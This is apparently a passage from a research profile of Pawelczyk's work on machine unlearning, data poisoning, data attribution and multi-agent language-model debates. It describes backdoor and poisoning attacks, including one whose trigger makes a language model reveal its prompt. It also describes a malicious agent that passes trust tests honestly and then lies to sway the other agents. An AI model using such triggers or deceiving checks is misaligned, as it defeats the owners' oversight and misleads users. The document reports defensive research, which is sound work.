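A more practical problem is that the bank has to keep the record Alice asked it to delete, because every prompt must include that record with a false rating. The paper acknowledges that attackers might be able to extract the prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest using the method to patch a model until its owner can update or retrain it, which seems the most defensible use.

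### Poisoned data as a test of unlearning

Membership tests such as LiRA-Forget check whether a model is unusually confident about the forgotten examples, but they miss other effects that training data can have on a model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests unlearning on effects that the researchers planted. They poisoned a small part of the training data, trained a model on the full set, gave the unlearning method a complete list of the poisoned examples, and checked whether the effect went away. Pawelczyk wrote the paper with Jimmy Di, Yiwei Lu and Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo, Ayush Sekhari of MIT, and Neel. He gave a spotlight talk on it at an ICML workshop in 2024, and it appeared at ICLR 2025.

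The four kinds of poisoning have different aims:

- An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy in general.
- A targeted attack makes it misclassify particular inputs that the attacker has chosen.
- A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a certain word.
- Gaussian poisoning, which the paper introduces, does no noticeable harm. It leaves a hidden trace that a tester can look for later.

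For Gaussian poisoning, the tester adds random noise ξ, with standard deviation ε in every pixel, to some of the training images and keeps a copy of the noise. After training, the tester goes back to each original, noise-free image and computes the gradient g, which describes how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The test statistic measures how well this gradient lines up with the stored noise:

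I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

If the model never trained on the noise, g and ξ are independent, and I follows a standard normal distribution. If it did, the mean shifts from 0 by some amount μ. An auditor who accepts a 1% false positive rate then detects a fraction 1 − Φ(2.33 − μ) of the noisy images, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

In one run with 750 noisy images, the average shift was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards. For a single image, the formula gives detection rates of only about 2.4% and 1.8% at these shifts. But if no trace were left, the average over 750 images would typically lie within 0.04 of zero. The shift after unlearning was about six times that, so the trace had clearly survived.

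The usual membership test, based on the model's error, did no better than chance at a 1% false positive rate even before unlearning, so most of the unlearning methods appeared to pass it. The Gaussian test is also faster to run. It takes about half a minute for the image model and requires only one training run, whereas LiRA-Forget requires a set of extra models. For text, the tester adds the noise to the numerical representations of the words.

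### Eight methods, none of which works throughout

The study used two models. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, was fine-tuned to classify 25,000 film reviews. Each unlearning method could use at most 10% of the computation of the original training. The table shows results for ResNet-18 with 750 poisoned images, 1.5% of the training set. The third column gives accuracy after the indiscriminate attack, and the fourth gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate after Gaussian poisoning. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

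| Method | What it does | Accuracy (%) | Gaussian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 81.67 | 0.028 |
| Gradient descent | continues training on the remaining data | 87.71 | 0.028 |
| Noisy gradient descent | does the same with random noise in each step | 10 | 0.015 |
| Gradient ascent | increases the error on the forget set | 10 | 0.018 |
| NegGrad+ | combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the rest | 10 | 0.024 |
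| CFk | continues training the last few layers only | 71.20 | 0.027 |
| EUk | retrains the last few layers from scratch | 49.90 | 0.026 |
| SCRUB | trains a copy to disagree with the original on the forget set only | 85.48 | – |
| SSD | shrinks parameters that matter most for the forget set | – | – |
| Retraining | starts again without the forget set | 89.24 | 0.01 |

Plain gradient descent did best against the indiscriminate attack. The poisoned model was 7.57 percentage points less accurate than a retrained one, and gradient descent recovered 6.04 of those points, about 80%, with a tenth of the computation. But it removed none of the Gaussian trace. Noisy gradient descent removed about 70% of that trace and kept accuracy at 87.3% in the Gaussian test, yet the paper lists its accuracy at 10% against the indiscriminate attack, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

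The targeted and backdoor attacks were harder to undo. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of the targeted attack on ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy by more than ten points, and it brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the Gaussian trace in GPT-2 but did not remove the backdoor. No method works against all of the attacks, though some methods work against some of them.

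The paper criticizes SCRUB more harshly than its results justify. It says that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate poisoning, but the table shows that SCRUB recovered half of the lost accuracy, and about three quarters with 1,250 poisoned images. The indiscriminate attack was also artificial, because the researchers put no limit on how much they could alter the poisoned images, and they acknowledge that such attacks may not be realistic.

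Gradient descent can work well for a model owner who only wants to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of the eight methods is reliable enough for an owner who must be sure that a backdoor is gone.

The eight methods do not include in-context unlearning, Pawelczyk's own method, so the study provides no direct evidence about it. In-context unlearning would be hard to test this way because it handled at most 20 forgotten examples, and the study's smallest forget set of images had 750.

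### Why the methods might fail

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the model much further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the computing limit allows. To test this, they used logistic regression on features from a ResNet-18. Such a model has a single best solution, so they could measure exactly how far it moves when examples are removed. Removing 384 poisoned images moved it much further than removing 384 random clean ones, for both the indiscriminate and the targeted attack.

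The second explanation is that, in linear regression, each clean example can only push the model's weights along the line of its own features. If the poison has moved the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the clean examples' features, further training on clean data will barely move them back.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 artificial examples with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 carried useful information. They compared removing 1,000 poisoned examples with removing 3,200 clean ones, chosen so that the model had to move equally far in both cases. Training on clean data moved the model almost at right angles to the direction needed to remove the poisoned examples. They concluded that an unlearning method has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

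This second explanation does not fit well with the results for ResNet-18. The artificial data contained indiscriminate poison, the attack against which training on clean data worked best. The two could be reconciled if a model can regain its accuracy without returning to the parameters that retraining would have produced. Using the poisoned examples is evidently not enough either, since gradient ascent uses them and reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Both explanations are plausible, but experiments on linear models cannot establish that they hold for deep networks.

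### Later evaluations

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, give a different reason for distrusting gradient ascent. If a forget set is a random sample of the data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on any new data. They prove that the probability of the two accuracies differing by at least ε is no more than

2 exp(−2nε²)

where n is the size of the forget set. For 750 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is below 5%. A method that deliberately raises the error on these examples is therefore moving away from the retrained model. What the model knows about them is mostly what it knows about similar examples, so the damage spreads.

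In their experiments with a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, gradient ascent usually either changed little or ruined the model. Adding descent steps on the remaining data sometimes helped, but in one case removing 0.2% of the data this way took about 25% as much computation as retraining. These experiments used ordinary images rather than poisoned ones, but a poisoned image is often still largely ordinary, which may be why gradient ascent did so much damage in Pawelczyk's study. The result also confirms that gradient ascent, which in-context unlearning beat, is a weak baseline.

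*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and found more mixed results on poisoning. One attack swapped the labels of pairs of classes. With 2,500 wrong labels, the ℓ1-sparsity method restored accuracy, but the model still reproduced many of the wrong labels. With 5,000, ℓ1-sparsity struck the best balance of all the methods. Such reversals support Pawelczyk's view that a method's success in one setting is little evidence of how it will perform in another.

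Their other attack was a simple backdoor, in which a small patch in the corner of an image makes the model choose the wrong class. SCRUB, SSD and all but five of the other methods they tested removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy high. This limits what one can conclude from the title of Pawelczyk's paper, because unlearning can remove some poisons. The failures are clearest with attacks whose effects are subtler or more carefully optimised.

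Li and colleagues also found that membership tests can give opposite results. After one method, SalUn, unlearned a fifth of the images in one class, a test that checks whether the model's predictions are correct classified none of these images as unseen. Another test, which measures how uncertain the predictions are, classified all of them as unseen. For a retrained model, the two tests classified 7% and 19% of the images as unseen. A developer who reported only one test could make SalUn look like a complete failure or a complete success.

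All of these studies give the unlearning method a full list of the examples to remove, which the victim of a real attack would rarely have. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a single input that the model gets wrong because of the poison. The method estimates how much each training example contributed to that mistake, then alters the input and its label and estimates again. It identifies poisoned examples by a consistent drop in their contribution, which most clean examples do not show.

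Once they had the list, retraining removed the attack. They report that SCRUB and SSD could also remove it if the list was reasonably accurate, but that both made the model much less accurate if the list included many clean examples. This result is more favourable than Pawelczyk's, though two of their three attacks were backdoors with changed labels. Even retraining can fail if the list is incomplete. They cite earlier work by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, who removed a random half of the poisoned examples in a simple backdoor attack, retrained the model, and found that the backdoor still worked.

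## Research on training data and the professorship in Vienna, 2025–2026

Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues used it to trace a model's mistake back to the poisoned examples behind it. A company could also use it to pay the people who supply its training data according to how much their data contributed. But the company would then calculate the scores that determine its own bill, and the suppliers could hardly check them. Pawelczyk worked on this problem in his last year at Harvard, before he moved to Vienna in February 2026.

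### Checking attribution scores

One way to find out what an example contributed is to retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data. Let x be a list with one entry per training example, +1 if the subset includes the example and −1 if it does not. Let f(x) be the output of a model trained on that subset, such as its confidence in a certain diagnosis. Attribution gives each example i a score aᵢ, chosen so that the sum

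a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N

predicts f(x) with the smallest possible mean squared error. Good scores take a huge amount of computation. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained three million small image classifiers to obtain theirs.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, a NeurIPS paper by Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), treats verifying data attribution as an exchange between two parties. The Prover has plenty of computing power and supplies the attribution scores. The Verifier can perform relatively few training runs and decides whether to accept the scores.

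The Verifier could train a few models on random subsets and measure how well the scores predict their outputs. Suppose the error is 0.22. That may be the best that any scores can achieve, or other scores may have an error of 0.022, and the company may have halved everyone's score to save half the payments. The Verifier therefore needs to know how far the submitted scores are from the best possible ones:

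error of the submitted scores − lowest possible error ≤ ε

The protocol guarantees that if both parties follow it, the Verifier has a probability of at least 1 − δ of accepting scores that meet this condition. If the Prover cheats, even with unlimited computing power, the Verifier has a probability of at most δ of accepting scores that violate the condition.

A method by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues estimates the lowest possible error without finding the best scores. It compares models trained on overlapping subsets to work out how much of the output depends on interactions between examples, which a sum of individual scores cannot capture. This takes on the order of 1/ε³ training runs. Karchmer and colleagues hand most of that work to the Prover:

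1. The Verifier sends the Prover about 1/ε³ random subsets, with the random seeds to use in training, and secretly picks about 1/ε² of them for spot checks.
2. The Prover trains a model on every subset and returns the models together with the attribution scores.
3. The Verifier repeats the training runs picked for spot checks and stops if any result differs.
4. The Verifier estimates the lowest possible error from the Prover's models and the error of the submitted scores from about 1/ε² training runs of its own. It accepts the scores if the two errors are close enough.

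With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the Prover trains 1,000 models and the Verifier retrains 100 of them. A Prover who falsifies 30 results has about a 4% chance of escaping detection. Karchmer and colleagues prove that the estimate remains accurate even if a few false results go undetected.

The number of training runs the Verifier needs grows as log(1/δ)/ε² and does not depend on the size of the dataset. At ε = 0.01, that is around 10,000 runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The Verifier also needs the full training data, so the protocol suits an auditor better than someone who has sold the company a single record.

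The guarantee also does not protect each individual. If every subset includes each example with probability one half, the gap in the condition above equals the sum of the squared differences between the submitted scores and the best ones. With 1,000 equally influential contributors, an output between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01, halving everyone's score could produce a gap of up to 0.25, which the Verifier would probably notice. Setting ten people's scores to zero would produce a gap of at most 0.01, which the guarantee allows.

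### Ten experiments in one training run

Language models usually go through pretraining, the expensive first stage in which they learn to predict text, only once. To study how a certain kind of text affects a model, researchers have typically needed a separate training run for each question. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) combined ten experiments in a single run. The paper, which Pawelczyk wrote with Sebastian Bordt of the University of Tübingen, appeared at ICLR 2026.

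Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The experiments modified 3.7 billion of these, or 1.8%. The original model served as the control. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The table shows six of the experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

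| Experiment | What the researchers added | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | texts about invented entities | 26 million | The model answered 25% of questions about them correctly |
| Mathematical reasoning | artificial school-level problems | 180 million | It improved, even on problems slightly harder than those in training |
| Benchmark contamination | test questions with their answers | 106 million | Scores rose by about 1 point after 4 repetitions and 19 after 144 |
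| Poisoning | texts with a trigger | 235 million | The trigger made the model reveal much more of its prompt |
| Verbatim memorisation | altered copies of passages, never the originals | 1.1 billion | It completed 74.4% of the originals word for word |
| Gaussian watermarks | noise in the numerical representations of words | 210 million | The noise remained detectable after training |

In the knowledge experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted how often the invented facts appeared during training. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the likelihood the model assigned to the facts and updated their frequency in the remaining data. The final likelihood was 0.05, below the target of 0.08.

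The effect of contamination grew with model size. The attack that extracts the prompt worked even on models with 179 million parameters, but the mathematical training helped only models with at least 546 million.

The watermarks adapt the Gaussian test from Pawelczyk's data-poisoning study. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared them with planted strings of rare tokens, with each watermark or string appearing only once in training. The Gaussian noise was easier to detect than the rare tokens, and an ordinary membership test on unmarked text found nothing. Noise added late in training was easier to detect than noise added early. They concluded that the watermarks are a reliable way to audit where training data came from. But the noise goes into the model's internal representation of the text, so only the developer can add it, and a newspaper that suspects a company of training on its articles cannot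 use the method.

### Checking for interference

Running the experiments together is only valid if they do not affect each other's results. Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, far too many to train a model for each. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead propose continual pretraining dependence testing (CPDT), which uses short training runs:

1. Take a partly trained model and continue its training for a few steps, with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment.
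2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose material the model has not seen.
3. Repeat this for each experiment, then once with all the material together.

Two experiments interfere if material from one changes the outcome of the other. To see whether the test could detect interference, the researchers first tried it on benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Among their own experiments, they found only small, statistically insignificant effects. The test did not suit the experiment on verbatim memorisation.

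A short test like this could miss interference that builds up slowly or occurs only in particular combinations of experiments. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings, though not necessarily the same numbers. This provides some further reassurance that the experiments did not interfere with each other. They also had little effect on the model's general ability. On 10,000 benchmark questions held out of the training data, the original model scored 55.51% and the modified one 55.15%.

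Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the approach for experiments that change little of the data and clearly affect one behaviour. Two experiments on similar behaviours, or one that replaces much of the data, would be more likely to interfere.

### Learning from a weaker model

Training data can also come from another model. Collin Burns and colleagues had found that a large model trained on a smaller model's answers often performs better than the smaller model. In *Generalizing Trust*, a 2026 ACL paper, Sun, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether the same holds for fairness, robustness and privacy. This matters when correct answers are hard to obtain and developers must rely on a weaker model's labels.

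In the preprint, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a teacher with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million, both from the open Pythia family. They measured four properties:

- fairness, as the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicts a high income;
- robustness to changes of style, such as film reviews with Shakespearean wording;
- robustness to text that an attacker has altered to mislead the model;
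- privacy, as the share of text from the emails used in training that an attacker can extract.

They compared three ways of training. In the first, neither model received special training for the property. In the second, only the teacher did, for example through a penalty for treating men and women differently. In the third, both did. A "yes" in the table means the student did better than its teacher on the property, so a student that matched a fair teacher would count as a "no".

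| Special training | Fairness | Style changes | Altered text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | no | yes | yes | no |
| Teacher only | no | yes | no | no |
| Both models | yes | yes | yes | no |

The middle row is the most direct test of whether a student acquires these properties from its teacher. In this test, the student outperformed its teacher only in robustness to style changes, with 75% accuracy compared with the teacher's 72%. But it also outperformed the teacher on this property when neither had special training, so the student may be more robust simply because it is larger. A fair teacher made the student fairer than it would otherwise have been, but not fairer than the teacher.

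When both models receive special training, the student learns fairness directly as well as from its teacher. None of the three strategies separates these effects by giving a student fairness training on labels from an ordinary teacher. The results support training both models for the property, but they are weak evidence that trustworthiness passes from teacher to student. The pattern also depended on model size. With a teacher of 70 million parameters, the student no longer gained robustness to altered text, even when both models had special training.

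The results for privacy were the opposite. An attacker could extract 45% of the tested text from the student when neither model had privacy training, 44% when only the teacher had it, and 26% when both did, compared with 14% from the privacy-trained teacher. The student had little chance of passing this test. It was trained on different emails from the teacher, so the teacher's protection did not cover them. Larger models also tend to memorise more, and even a large model trained on the correct data was no more private than the small one.

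### The professorship in Vienna

Pawelczyk leads the Responsible Machine Learning Group in the Faculty of Computer Science. The University of Vienna calls his post a tenure-track professorship in Responsible Computing, while Pawelczyk describes himself as Assistant Professor for Responsible AI. In the university's job advertisement *PhD Positions in Responsible AI*, the group was looking for its first three doctoral researchers, with a deadline in May 2026 and a start in August. The advertised topics include unlearning, privacy, data attribution, systems of several AI agents, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

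In January 2026 he gave a keynote on machine unlearning at the Huawei Tech Summit in Helsinki. He is an area chair for the 2026 editions of NeurIPS and the data-mining conference KDD, overseeing the review of submitted papers.

His work on agents began with a preprint from March 2026, written with researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) asked how one malicious agent can sway a group of language models that discuss a question. They found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology describes these discussions well. In this model, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its original opinion, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. If the other agents are not attached to their original opinions, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually convinces them all.

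In experiments with six agents, one of which defended a wrong answer, the attack succeeded 65% of the time when all communication ran through the attacker and 33% when all the agents could talk to each other. As a defence, the system's owner tested the agents on questions with known answers and told them how much to trust each other. With GPT-5 mini, this reduced the success rate from 19% to 2%. But an attacker that answered the test questions correctly before it began to lie succeeded 83% of the time. Further tests at random intervals reduced this to 35%, which was still higher than the success rate of an ordinary attacker with no defence in place.

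### Stated views

While at Harvard, Pawelczyk wrote that aligning machine-learning models with human values seemed to him "one of the most critical problems we can be working on now". His idea of alignment is broad, since the work he listed under this aim includes his papers on recourse, privacy and unlearning.

On his current website, Pawelczyk summarises computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" as the view that more data and computation are the most reliable path to advanced AI. He agrees that this describes how today's large models develop, but gives several reasons for choosing data carefully. Some uses require small, efficient models, for which the right data matter more than the amount. Even large models have only a limited supply of varied, high-quality web text to learn from. Training on all the text on the web also risks producing models that repeat private information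 or harmful content.

The shared training run offers some support for this view, since artificial problems making up 0.09% of the data improved mathematical reasoning. The smallest model did not benefit from these problems, however, so the run does not show that careful selection can replace scale. The case for keeping private or harmful material out of the training data is stronger, because the unlearning methods in his earlier study were poor at removing the effects of poisoned data.
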